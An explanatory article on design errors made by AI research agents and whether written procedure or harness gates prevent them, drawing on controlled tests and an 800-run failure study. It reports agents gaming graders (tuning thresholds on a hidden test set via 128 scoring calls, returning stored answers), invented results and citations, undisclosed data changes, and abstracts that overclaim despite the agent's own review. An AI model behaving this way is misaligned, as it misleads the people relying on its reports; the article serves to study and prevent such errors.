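# Experimental design errors made by AI research agents, and whether written procedure prevents them

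## How AI research agents work, and what counts as a design error

An AI research agent is a language model that plans experiments, writes and runs the code for them, and reports the results, over many steps and with little or no human help. Most of these agents work on machine learning, where an experiment is a program and needs no laboratory. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) use a slightly wider definition in *Autonomous Research Agents*. They count a system if a language model drives it through at least one stage of research and the system, rather than a person, chooses the next action within that stage.

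A design error is a fault in how an agent set up, ran or interpreted an experiment that leaves the conclusion unsupported, even if the code runs perfectly. Human researchers made these errors long before agents did. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected 20 reviews from 17 scientific fields, which together found machine learning errors affecting 329 papers. All 20 reviews found test data contaminating the results. Agents change the scale and supervision of this work, because an agent can try dozens of variants in an afternoon and the person who reads its report often never opens the code.

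### One run, from question to report

Suppose an agent is asked whether a new learning-rate schedule, a rule for how fast a network learns at each point in its training, improves an image classifier. The software around the model, known as the harness, sends the model this question and a list of tools, such as a command line, a file editor and a web search. The model replies with text that includes a tool call, for instance a command to start a training script. The harness executes the command, adds the output or error message to the conversation, and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until the model submits a report or the budget runs out. The 800 runs collected in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took 92 steps on average.

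Fei and colleagues divide a run into six stages. During ideation, the model turns the question into a plan and a hypothesis that the new schedule will beat the standard one on two public datasets. It then retrieves earlier work and looks for a published score to beat. During execution, it writes the training code, fixes crashes and picks the settings. It then analyses the logs to decide whether the difference between the schedules is real, writes the paper, and reviews it.

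The model makes nearly every scientific decision, including which dataset to use, which comparison to make, how many repetitions to run, when to stop, and what to leave out. The harness sets the limits, including which files the agent can open, how much computing time it has, whether it can reach the internet, and whether its report must meet any conditions before it goes out. A harness can be very simple. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave ordinary coding agents a scope, papers and tools, had a fresh agent review every result, and asked for a write-up.

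The full record of a run, called its trajectory, includes the messages, tool calls, code, logs, data files and report. Most design errors are visible only in this full record. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, had a language model look for methodological faults in agent-written papers. It classified 51% of cases correctly from the paper alone and 74% when it also had the logs and code. Outsiders often cannot make that check, because many systems do not release the full record. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces that would let someone reproduce a run.

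### What can go wrong

A careful experimenter splits the data into three sets. The network learns from the training set, and the experimenter compares versions of it on the validation set, then scores the final version once on the test set. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues supplied 2,000 examples for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Data leakage occurs when information from the evaluation data reaches training, tuning or the choice of a model, which inflates scores. An agent leaks a little information if it rescales its training images by the average brightness of all images, including test images, and much more if it picks its training schedule by test accuracy.

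Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that the experimenter chooses and the network does not learn. Typical errors are setting the learning rate to 0.001 without giving a reason, or tuning it for the new method while leaving the old method, the baseline, at its default. An improvement over an unfair baseline does not show that the new method is better. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes an agent that handled its baseline well. Before any training, it measured an unmodified language model at 0.4732 on IFEval, a test of instruction following. The agent could then recognise that its later training had made the model worse. A promising score of 0.52 also proved false when the agent evaluated on all 541 prompts.

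An ablation removes one component of a method to see what that component contributes. If the agent trains its classifier with both the new schedule and longer training, it has to test the longer training alone before attributing any improvement to the schedule. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to rediscover published findings, lists missing control conditions, experiments on very few samples, and wrong conclusions from correct data in its table of errors.

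A difference in scores can also come from chance. A random seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Changing the seed changes the score, so a one-point gain from a single seed may be luck. Agents also vary from run to run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that detecting one model upgrade required about 21 runs of each version.

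Overclaiming means stating a conclusion stronger than the experiment supports, or leaving out results that weaken it. "The new schedule consistently improves accuracy" is an overclaim if the agent tried one dataset and one seed. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) suggests that this happens easily. In records of agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model, only 16% of the experiments that the agent read as improvements truly beat the best result so far. Later experiments built on 91% of these supposed improvements.

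The remaining errors concern the numbers in the report. Fabrication is reporting a number or procedure for which no run exists, such as an accuracy on a dataset that the code never loaded. Misattribution is reporting a real number from the agent's files for the wrong experiment, metric or run. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper in which an agent gave 0.1000 as the result of one of its models. The value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, but the entry that fits the sentence best is a configuration setting, and human annotators judged that the number came from the wrong source. A simple search for the number would have missed this error, and misattribution was more common than fabrication in the study's sample. A search can also wrongly suggest fabrication, because the agent may have computed a number and never saved it.

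These terms are coarse, and Fei and colleagues distinguish 45 patterns of failure, but they cover most of what studies of research agents count.

### The best of twenty

Post-hoc selection means running many variants and reporting the one that scored best as if the experimenter had chosen it in advance. The resulting report can be misleading even when every number in it is genuine.

Suppose an agent tries twenty configurations of its classifier, all with a true accuracy of exactly 80%, and scores each on 1,000 test items. A configuration will get about 800 right, but the count varies by chance, and the standard error of the score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.26 percentage points. On average, the highest of the twenty scores overstates the true accuracy, even though the score of any one configuration picked in advance does not.

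If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the reported score will exceed the true one, on average, by the standard error times the expected largest of twenty draws from a standard normal distribution. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the exact formula for that expected value. For the largest of *n* draws it reduces to *n* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(*x*) d*x*, where φ is the bell curve and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a draw falls below *x*. For twenty draws this is about 1.87, and multiplying by the standard error of 1.26 points gives about 2.4 points. So the agent will report roughly 82.4% on average, an apparent improvement of 2.4 points over a baseline that is equally good.

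The multiplier grows slowly, from 1.03 for four candidates to 1.77 for sixteen, according to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026). Hu and Tang warn against the common shortcut √(2 ln *n*), which is accurate only for large *n*. For twenty configurations, it would predict an inflation of 3.1 points.

The weak assumption here is that the scores are independent. All twenty configurations are tested on the same 1,000 items, so if that sample happens to contain many easy images, all twenty scores rise together. This shared rise doesn't add to the inflation from picking the highest score. Luck can separate the configurations only on items that some get right and others get wrong. Two independent classifiers with 80% accuracy would disagree in this way on 32% of items. If each pair disagrees on only 10%, the same calculation gives an inflation of about 1.3 points,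 because the inflation is proportional to the square root of the disagreement rate.

Real models resemble one another. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 image classifiers on one test set in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. They found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. Models from a single hyperparameter search were also highly similar. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) measured how much their own model-search tool had inflated accuracy by reporting its best test score. The inflation was 0.27 accuracy points, about a fifth of what the simple bound predicts.

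That matters because the tool's median lead over its better competitor across their classification datasets had been 0.10 points. Reusing an evaluation set also inflates scores much more when the set is small. Hu and Tang let language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scored better on the same evaluation items. With 16 items, the final score exceeded accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 points; with 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

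The agent can easily avoid this by picking its winner on the validation set and scoring only that configuration, once, on the test set. The expected result is then 80% again. Trying twenty configurations is ordinary research, but it is an error to present the score that selected the winner as an unbiased measure of it.

### Remedies, from weakest to strongest enforcement

The proposed remedies differ mainly in what happens when the agent does not comply.

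| Remedy | What it is | If the agent does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A sentence in the prompt, such as "do not tune on the test set" | Nothing happens |
| Checklist or skill file | Longer guidance; an agent loads a skill file when it judges the file relevant | Nothing happens, and the agent may never open the file |
| Mandatory self-review | A step in which the harness makes the model criticise its own work | The criticism is on record, but the report can stay as it was |
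| Separate reviewer | Another model call or agent that examines the work | The reviewer can object, and the first agent can disregard the objection |
| Gate | A check by software or a person that stops the work until a condition holds | The claim or report does not go out |
| Removal of access | A harness that keeps the test labels, or extra computing time, out of reach | The agent cannot commit the error by that route |

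The main difference in this ordering is between a gate and all the weaker measures, which add text to the model's context and rely on the model to act on it. Fei and colleagues write that self-review "is just more text" from the same model in the same run, and that nothing forces the agent to change the report. The review would become a gate if, as they suggest, the harness refused a report whose own review calls the result uninterpretable until either the result or the claim changes.

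In *ResearchLoop*, Xia and Wang (2026) built a system that allows a claim into a paper as a result only if it passes an evidence check. For each class of claim, a person lists the evidence required, such as run records and a locked baseline. Software then checks that the files exist, that their contents match, or that their digital fingerprints are correct. Xia and Wang argue that the list must be kept outside the agent, because an agent that keeps its own record of claims and evidence can also rewrite it.

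Removing access is a stronger measure, and it leaves nothing to check. Zhang and Zhao's tool originally checked the time only between candidates, so searches with a 60-second budget took a median of 120 seconds. In the corrected version, a separate process kills any search that exceeds its budget plus a fixed grace period.

A strongly enforced safeguard may still prevent only a narrow range of errors. A gate that checks whether a log exists will pass a badly designed experiment with a complete log, and hiding the test labels does not prevent an untuned baseline. Some errors leave nothing for a gate to check. Fei and colleagues point out that when an agent never considers a second hypothesis, there is no trace of one to compare with the first. Weaker remedies take less effort and can at least address such errors, and Xia and Wang concede that checklists may be enough for some projects.

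### What it takes to show that a procedure prevents an error

To show that a procedure prevents or reduces an error, an experiment must compare the same tasks with and without the procedure, on the same model and with the same budget, over enough runs to distinguish an effect from chance. If 30% of runs leak test data despite an instruction not to, the instruction does not guarantee compliance, but the rate without it might have been 30% or 90%. Similarly, an agent that makes no error under a checklist might have made none without it. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model at that time, and the same caution applies to a remedy.

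Someone other than the person who wrote the procedure should count the errors. Xia and Wang rightly compared conditions on the same 16 tasks, but they labeled the results with their own script, which counted a claim as supported if it referred to a file, table, metric or computation in the agent's workspace. A procedure that makes agents cite files will score well on that measure even if the files do not support the claims. Independent people who do not know which condition produced a report would be better judges, though they are slow and trajectories are long.

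Many studies therefore use a model judge, a language model that grades runs against written criteria, and measure its agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa. Kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Fei and colleagues' judge reached a kappa of 0.75 when it could open the run's files, compared with 0.53 for a single model call that was given only the transcript.

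Finally, the comparison has to rule out that the agent simply made fewer claims. Suppose an agent makes 40 claims without the procedure, 10 of them unsupported, and 12 claims with it, 1 of them unsupported. The unsupported share falls from 25% to about 8%, but the number of supported claims also falls, from 30 to 11. Xia and Wang's full protocol did produce fewer claims than the ordinary prompts, and they regard this "claim suppression" as a quality filter. It may be one, but we can distinguish a filter from a general reluctance to report findings only by counting the supported claims on each side.

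## Controlled tests of two AI scientist systems

Luo and colleagues (September 2025) tested two open-source "AI scientist" systems, which take a research topic and return a finished paper, for four errors chosen in advance. For each error, they built an experiment in which an agent that made the error would produce measurable evidence of it. Most studies of research agents instead look for mistakes in finished runs.

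### The systems and the invented task

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su et al., 2025) describes the older of the two systems, released in January 2025. A person supplies a research idea, and language models prompted to act as a PhD student, a postdoc and an engineer review the literature, agree on a plan and prepare the data. One module then writes and repeatedly revises the experiment code, and another writes the report. The developers tested the system with OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview.

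The AI Scientist v2 followed in April 2025 and comes up with its own ideas. It searches a tree in which each node is one experiment, with its script, results and plots (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Scientist-v2*). The search has four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments and ablations. The best node from each stage is the starting point for the next. Originally, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code and GPT-4o gave feedback. Anthropic deprecated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in August 2025, so Luo and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini for the code and otherwise kept both systems' default models.

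All four tests use an invented task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning. The agent has to build a classifier that decides whether a sequence of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule. Because the task is invented, the models could not have seen the answers during training or read which datasets are easy, as they might have with well-known datasets. It also let the experimenters set each dataset's difficulty and the highest score an agent could legitimately reach.

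### Which datasets to test on

Researchers rarely test a method on every available dataset, and choosing easy ones can make a method look better than it is, even if every reported number is correct. Luo and colleagues made 20 versions of their task, each harder than the last in one respect, such as the variety of symbols. They gave the versions random five-letter names, shuffled the list for every run, and asked the system to choose four. Next to each name they put a supposed best previous accuracy, which was higher for the easier versions and was the only clue to difficulty.

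Agent Laboratory ignored the clue. It made a selection in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four datasets on the list. Random selection would produce those four about once in 4,845 attempts. When the experimenters removed the previous scores, it still took the first four 79.6% of the time. Because the list was in random order, this habit did not favour easy datasets. Real lists are not in random order, though, so an agent with this habit would reproduce any bias in how the list was ordered.

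The AI Scientist v2 did use the scores. The experimenters had it write 1,000 research ideas without running them, and 350 of the ideas named their datasets. Datasets from the easiest of five difficulty tiers made up 47.1% of the selections, compared with 20% for an even spread. Without the previous scores, the share was 18.0%, which had to be close to 20% because the system had no other way to tell which datasets were easy. The comparison therefore shows that the preference for easy datasets depends on the scores, and that hiding them removes it. Hiding them is hardly a practical remedy, though, because a researcher needs earlier results to compare against.

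It is less clear that the system was trying to make its method look good. The task text asked for datasets that "align with your algorithm's strengths", which comes close to inviting a favourable choice. It also asked for improvements over the previous scores. A high previous score leaves little room for improvement, so a system trying to beat those scores should have chosen datasets where they were low.

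### Label noise as a trap for leakage

If 20% of the labels in a test set are flipped at random, a classifier that has learned the true rule perfectly will score 80%. Without access to the test labels, a classifier can beat that only by luck. Training on them can raise its score much higher.

Luo and colleagues built a dataset of 20,000 training, 5,000 validation and 10,000 test examples and flipped either 20% or 30% of the labels. In half the runs they flipped labels in all three sets, and in the other half only in the validation and test sets. They told the systems that the best known accuracy was 80% or 70%, but not that labels had been flipped. Each system did 20 runs.

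Neither system leaked test data as the experimenters had defined it, but some scores exceeded the cap because the systems had changed the data. Agent Laboratory once reported 71.0% where the cap was 70%, and its code showed that it had used only a subset of the data. In another run it made up its own dataset, noting in the log that this would speed up prototyping. Neither run's paper disclosed the change. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the cap in five runs, scoring 80.3% in one, 97.5% in another and 100% in the other three. In those runs it had also cut down the supplied data or generated new data, and its papers did not always say so.

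That is a serious error, because a reader would take 100% as a spectacular result on the benchmark named in the paper. It differs from leakage, but a later talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), blurs the two by answering yes to the rhetorical question of whether such systems look at test data. The 40 runs do not support that answer, although agents in later studies did access test data.

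The trap also catches leakage only when it inflates accuracy by a large amount. Five of Agent Laboratory's runs scored about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing on a balanced dataset, and such a system could gain 20 points from leakage and still stay under the cap. With a test set of this size, choosing the best of twenty equally good classifiers by their test scores would add less than one point, so a system whose accuracy without leakage was 75% could do this in every run without the experimenters noticing.

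The AI Scientist v2 had already contaminated a test set in a different way. Yamada and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance. When they checked that paper's code, they found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. The data were short synthetic arithmetic expressions, so presumably many of them were generated twice. The noise experiment could not have revealed this error, because the systems received data that was already split correctly.

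### Two metrics that disagree

An agent can also mislead by computing several measures of success and reporting the kindest. To test for this, Luo and colleagues needed two measures with an equal claim to be the right one. Shape-weighted accuracy (SWA) counts each sequence in proportion to the number of different shapes in it:

SWA = Σ *C*ₛ(*S*ᵢ) · 1[correctᵢ] / Σ *C*ₛ(*S*ᵢ)

Here *C*ₛ(*S*ᵢ) is the number of distinct shapes in sequence *i*, from one to four, and 1[correctᵢ] is 1 if the classifier got that sequence right and 0 otherwise. Colour-weighted accuracy (CWA) uses the number of distinct colours instead.

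The experimenters then flipped test labels only among sequences with all four shapes, which lowers SWA more than CWA. In a second version, they flipped labels only among sequences with all four colours, which lowers CWA more than SWA. A simple baseline classifier scored 68.0% on SWA and 71.5% on CWA in the first version, and 66.6% on SWA and 61.6% on CWA in the second. An agent that reports only the higher-scoring metric would choose CWA in the first version and SWA in the second.

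Agent Laboratory, by contrast, reported SWA alone in all 20 runs where the prompt listed SWA first, including the ten in which SWA was the lower score. The logs show that the system chose the metric while planning, before it had any results. When the prompt listed CWA first, 17 of 20 runs reported both metrics. The other three reported only SWA, which was the higher score in each, but three runs are too few to establish a pattern.

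The AI Scientist v2 reported both metrics in 22 of its 40 runs. In 16 it reported neither and instead used the F1 score (another common accuracy measure), the training loss or a measure of its own. The phrase "metrics like" in the instructions left some room for this, but the instructions also required test results on the metrics provided.

Luo and colleagues found no evidence of intentional misuse. An item's position in a list explains most of Agent Laboratory's choices of both datasets and metrics, so a warning against cherry-picking would probably do little to change them. Fixing the metrics before the run would address the problem directly, and Luo and colleagues recommend standard protocols for specifying them.

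### The step that picks the winner

Both systems try many versions of an experiment, and a separate model call decides which version to build on. In Agent Laboratory, the model gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1, and the system selects the one with the highest score. In The AI Scientist v2, the model compares all the candidates at once and picks the best. Luo and colleagues call this step the reward function, and in both systems it has access to the test results.

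They checked whether those results affect the choice. They took five candidates from the log of each of 20 projects, picking candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then copied each set and reversed only the order of the test scores, so that the candidate with the best validation score now had the worst test score. A selection step that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates from both sets. Each system chose ten times per project, which gives 200 choices in each column below.

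| Candidate's rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, true test scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, true test scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

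The AI Scientist v2 never chose the weakest candidate when the test scores were genuine, but chose it about half the time when that candidate was given the best test score. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but by less. The significance tests wrongly treat the 200 choices as independent, when they come from only 20 projects, but this hardly matters with shifts this large.

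The experiment shows that test scores influence the selection, but not how much they inflate the results in finished papers. In an ordinary run, the candidate that scores best on validation usually also scores best on the test set, in which case the bias changes nothing. If five candidates each have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent, picking the one with the best test score overstates its accuracy by about half a percentage point with 10,000 test items and about 1.5 points with 1,000. However, The AI Scientist v2 makes such choices repeatedly, over as many as 57 experiments, and each stage builds on the previous stage's winner.

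An instruction to the model that writes the paper would not prevent this error, because the system selects the winning experiment before the writing starts. In the source code of *Agent Laboratory*, which Schmidgall and colleagues published, the writing prompt instructs the model to include only results that the system has run and saved. The winning experiment satisfies that rule because it did run and its score is in the log. The separate prompt for the selection step instructs the model to judge how well the code "followed the plan, built the code, and got the proper output", and contains no rule about test data. The example notes that come with the software even call for an experiment "aimed at maximizing performance on the test set" of a mathematics benchmark.

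The AI Scientist v2 divides the work in the same way. Its writing prompt tells the model to report truthfully, while another model call compares the candidates' metrics, training curves and plots. According to a code walk-through by codepointer, *Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*, the selection prompt warns the model against relying too heavily on validation loss, since candidates may have been trained on different objectives. This advice is reasonable, but it may make the model more likely to rely on a test score if one is visible. The system also reruns each stage's winner with three random seeds, which would expose a lucky start to training but not luck with the test items, because changing the seed does not supply new ones.

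The task text in these experiments told both systems to tune on the validation set. But Agent Laboratory's selection prompt receives only the plan, the code and the output, so the instruction reaches that step only if an earlier step copied it into the plan. Luo and colleagues did not test a version without the instruction, or one with it in the selection prompt, so we cannot tell from their results how much such an instruction helps. Changing the harness so that the selection step receives only validation results is a more dependable fix.

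### Would newer models do better?

The study covers two systems and one synthetic task, and its models date from 2024 and early 2025. Luo and colleagues advise caution about applying the results to other systems or fields. A more capable model might well disregard the order of a list or avoid choosing by test score, but the software would still expose test scores to the selection step.

Sakana AI, which develops The AI Scientist, reports that newer models produce better papers, as graded by its Automated Reviewer model, but it still lists methodological rigour among the system's weaknesses. Automated reviewers can give higher scores than human reviewers do. When Schmidgall and colleagues compared the two on Agent Laboratory's papers, the automated reviews averaged 6.1 out of 10 and the human reviews 3.8. Higher grades are also weak evidence about the quality of the underlying experiments,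 as the last part of Luo and colleagues' study shows.

### Auditing the paper or the whole run

For the auditing experiment, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects for each of the four errors, half with the error and half without. Leakage and metric misuse were too rare in the systems' own output, so the researchers planted those errors. For leakage, they rewrote the code so that the training data included the test set, and edited the logs to match. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged every project both with and without access to the logs and code.

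| Error | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

Half the projects contained the error, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the auditor with only the paper did no better. For leakage, the design partly explains this result, because the planted changes were in the code and logs, and if the paper was left unchanged, it contained no sign of them. But the accepted workshop paper from The AI Scientist v2 shows the same problem without a planted error. Its three reviewers gave it 6, 7 and 6 out of 10 and criticized its motivation and its narrow range of models and tasks. The developers found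 the overlap between training and test data when they read the code.

The auditor with full access still wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects. If one paper in ten had an error, fewer than a quarter of the papers it flagged would actually contain one. That makes it useful for deciding which runs a person should inspect, but far too unreliable to reject papers by itself. Its prompts may also have made it less accurate. The published prompt for post-hoc selection ends with a question about whether the paper involves data leakage, which looks like a copying mistake.

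Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for any AI-generated paper. They acknowledge that their methods may miss misconduct that the logs don't record.

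## What went wrong in 800 research runs

Luo and colleagues chose four errors in advance and built experiments to detect them. Fei and colleagues instead had agents attempt 100 research tasks, read what the agents produced, and compiled a list of 45 failure patterns. These patterns occur 12,712 times in the 800 runs of their collection, AutoResearchEval (August 2026), counting each pattern at most once per run, which is an average of about 16 patterns per run.

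### The tasks and the agents

The tasks come from published papers in biology, chemistry, physics, medicine, geophysics, materials science and scientific computing. Fei and colleagues started with 5,878 papers and dropped those that needed a wet laboratory or private data. For an open-ended task, the agent is told what the field believed before the paper appeared and what remained unexplained, but not the paper's method or findings. In one task, the agent must determine whether soil buried under volcanic ash can store enough carbon to offset the carbon dioxide from the eruption.

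Seventy tasks are open-ended in this way. The other 30 give the agent a score to improve. They follow the method of *NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which turned papers from Nature-family journals into tasks with a hidden test set. The two groups differ in field and type of question, but the published failure rates combine them.

Eight models attempted each task once, with a four-hour limit. Six ran in Anthropic's Claude Code harness: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen 3.7 Max, GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5 mini ran in OpenAI's Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash ran in Google's Gemini CLI.

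### Labelling the failures

Experts read complete runs, including code, logs and data files, and wrote down the problems they saw. They grouped these problems into patterns and continued until further runs produced no new patterns. Three experts then independently labelled the same 50 runs and refined the definitions over five rounds, after which their agreement reached a kappa of 0.85.

A judge agent based on Claude Opus 5 labelled the full set. It could open the research agent's files, read the scoring service's source code, check the hidden answers and rerun calculations. Its kappa with the experts was 0.75. Experts agreed with 85% of the patterns it marked, and it found 81% of the patterns they had marked. Overall, it marked slightly fewer patterns than they did.

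That is good agreement for a difficult task, but the procedure encouraged long lists of faults. The judge's instructions asked for 25 to 40 distinct problems per run. Software normally rejected an audit that listed fewer than 28 problems, or fewer than three about the agent's self-review, and a second attempt had to list at least five more problems than the first. The experts are only a partial check on this, because they used the same rubric and their 50 runs had also shaped the definitions. Fei and colleagues report no audit of human research, so we do not know how many of the 45 patterns the judge would find in a sound paper.

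They are less confident in one group of patterns, Cognitive Depth & Adaptability, which includes narrow hypotheses, shallow literature searches, weak baselines and failures of self-review. Labelling these often requires a judgment about the agent's reasoning, whereas a mismatch between report and code is visible in the files. The group also includes the study's most common failure, in which an agent finds a serious flaw and leaves it in place. The study doesn't report agreement figures for individual patterns.

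### The main errors

Each model ran 100 tasks, so the figures for single models below are both counts and percentages.

| Failure | All runs | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5 mini | Range across eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaiming with concealed negative results | 78.1% | 86% | 69% | 69–88% |
| Conclusion that the method does not support | 77.5% | 80% | 73% | 72–81% |
| Code that differs from the described method | 72.1% | 63% | 54% | 54–87% |
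| Circular validation or reliance on shortcuts | 69.0% | 65% | 66% | 64–74% |
| Metric that does not fit the research goal | 68.1% | 64% | 71% | 64–74% |
| Claim that no code or log supports | 60.5% | 49% | 66% | 46–77% |
| Weak or missing baselines and ablations | 46.8% | 47% | 48% | 36–64% |
| Invented citations or methods | 39.0% | 14% | 66% | 14–66% |
| Invented results | 15.6% | 3% | 6% | 3–36% |
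| Fitting to the grader or leaking test data | 10.1% | 9% | 2% | 2–17% |

In one example of overclaiming, DeepSeek V4 Pro reported a 9.8-fold improvement in a detector. The score had risen from 0.015 to 0.150 on a scale that ends at 1. The ratio was correct, but a usable detector needs well over 0.5, so neither version worked. The agent had noted in its results that the absolute values were low, but it called the relative comparison the robust finding.

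Code that doesn't match the report can be harder to spot. Gemini 3.5 Flash studied gravitational-wave signals for LISA, a planned space-based detector, and reported that it had used second-order corrections to the motion of a small body around a black hole. Its program never loaded real second-order data and instead contained a polynomial with coefficients the agent had typed in. The report's main conclusion, that LISA strictly needs the second-order corrections, depended on those coefficients.

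In circular validation, the agent builds the answer into the test. One task asked for a model that learns the behaviour of the Lorenz-96 system, a simplified model of the atmosphere, from noisy observations. GLM-5.2 wrote the known equations and their constant into its program and achieved an error of exactly zero. Simulations often fail in the same way. Claude Sonnet 5 simulated 400 farmers to find out whether private buyers or cooperatives include more of them. It set the reliability of payment at 0.72 for private buyers and 0.9 for cooperatives, which ensured that cooperatives came out ahead.

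The figure for unsuitable metrics is more doubtful and probably overstates how often agents chose badly. Fei and colleagues write that they judge open-ended tasks by the rigour of the process, not by agreement with the published answer. Yet their example of this failure is an agent that measured how the adoption of digital technology differs between small firms of different sizes, when the source paper had measured prediction error. The agent may have chosen a poor question, but it never saw the source paper's metric, so failing to match it is not a design error. Their example of an experiment that does not test its hypothesis, a pattern recorded in 52.5% of runs, has the same problem, so that rate is probably too high as well.

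By contrast, the 10.1% for grader-fitting and leakage may understate the problem. Fei and colleagues describe grader-fitting as the shortcut agents take when a task supplies a score, and only 240 of the 800 runs had one. If all 81 cases came from those runs, the rate there would be about a third, but the study doesn't report how many did. The category also includes cherry-picking, and some leaks are counted under other headings. In one of these, MiniMax M3 cleaned up noisy signals by fitting them to the formula that had generated them, which gave its classifier information about the correct class.

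### Better models invent less but still overclaim

The strongest models rarely made up results. The judge recorded invented results in three runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 36 for Qwen 3.7 Max. It recorded invented citations or methods in 14 runs by Opus and 66 by GPT-5 mini. Invented results did not decline steadily with capability, though, since the weaker GPT-5 mini had them in only six runs.

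Overclaiming showed no such improvement, and Opus overclaimed in more runs than GPT-5 mini. This does not show that GPT-5 mini was more careful, because it stopped prematurely in 44 runs, compared with seven for Opus, and an agent that does not finish an experiment has fewer results to exaggerate. Chance alone could also produce differences of up to about ten percentage points with 100 runs per model.

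Fei and colleagues conclude that all eight systems make unsupported claims at nearly the same rate, and that stronger models are unlikely to eliminate them. Their data support this for conclusions that go beyond the method, where the models differ by only nine points. The data support it less well for claims with no code or log behind them, which both Claude models made in fewer than half their runs and Qwen made in 77 of its runs. More capable models apparently keep better track of what they have run, but they are no more cautious when interpreting the results.

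### A threshold tuned by 128 calls to the grader

In one scored task, GLM-5.2 had to detect attacks in three datasets of network traffic. It trained ordinary classifiers, which score each record between 0 and 1, and then needed a threshold above which a record counts as positive.

The agent chose its thresholds using the hidden test set instead of validation data. It wrote a script that sent predictions for one threshold after another to the scoring service, read back the test accuracy, and kept the best threshold. The log contains 128 calls to the service. The agent set the final thresholds, 0.99992, 0.9955 and 0.9138, as defaults in its code.

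The agent used only access that the protocol allowed. Wang and colleagues let an agent submit repeatedly during its four hours, and each time the service returns exact scores on the hidden test data. Afterwards, a language model checks the run for "feedback gaming" and can void it. Wang and colleagues reviewed the tasks most at risk and found that frequent submission was overwhelmingly legitimate iteration. This run also passed the check, although Fei and colleagues classify it as grader-fitting.

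Their classification is better. An agent that submits a new method and learns that it scored badly has used a little information from the test set, while a loop that searches for the threshold with the highest test accuracy is tuning on the test set.

The size of the agent's gain is less clear. Fei and colleagues write that most of the margin over the published result came from tuning to the grader, but they report no score for a threshold chosen on separate data. Luck would probably add little to the score on a large test set, because neighbouring thresholds classify almost every record the same way. The extreme values suggest instead that the test traffic may differ from the training traffic in a way that only the test labels could reveal. The gain could then be substantial and still disappear on the next batch of traffic.

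The validity check did catch cruder cases. In one, an agent had to learn to solve differential equations from examples, but the task description gave the exact solution to one of the equations, and the agent submitted that formula without reading the training data. Another agent's program returned a stored answer, and the search that the task required was turned off by default. Comments in the code described this.

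### A broken baseline left in place

In the second case, which involved no grader, an agent investigated whether a simple, interpretable model can forecast the energy demand of heating and cooling systems as well as a neural network. Much of its work was careful. It downloaded real data, split them in time order so that the models never trained on data from the future, and computed scaling factors from the training period alone.

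The agent then reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower than the neural network's. But the network had an R² of 0.076, so it explained less than 8% of the variation in demand. The agent itself noted that such networks typically exceed 0.6. The network had evidently failed to train, so beating it was almost no evidence that the simple model was good.

In the review at the end of its report, the agent wrote that the baseline was "almost certainly broken" and that the main finding was "therefore uninterpretable", but the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure.

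Fei and colleagues say that a one-line change would have fixed the problem, either retraining the network or adding the baseline that the review had asked for, which predicts that demand will stay at its latest value. Retraining might have taken longer, since the agent did not know why the network had failed. Adding the baseline would have taken about one line, and the agent could also have easily removed the claim from the abstract.

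MiniMax M3 made a related error on a similar question. It reported that its simple model's forecasts were 8.2 times as accurate as a neural network's, but it had given recent demand values only to the simple model. It then found in its own analysis that the latest value was the most useful input.

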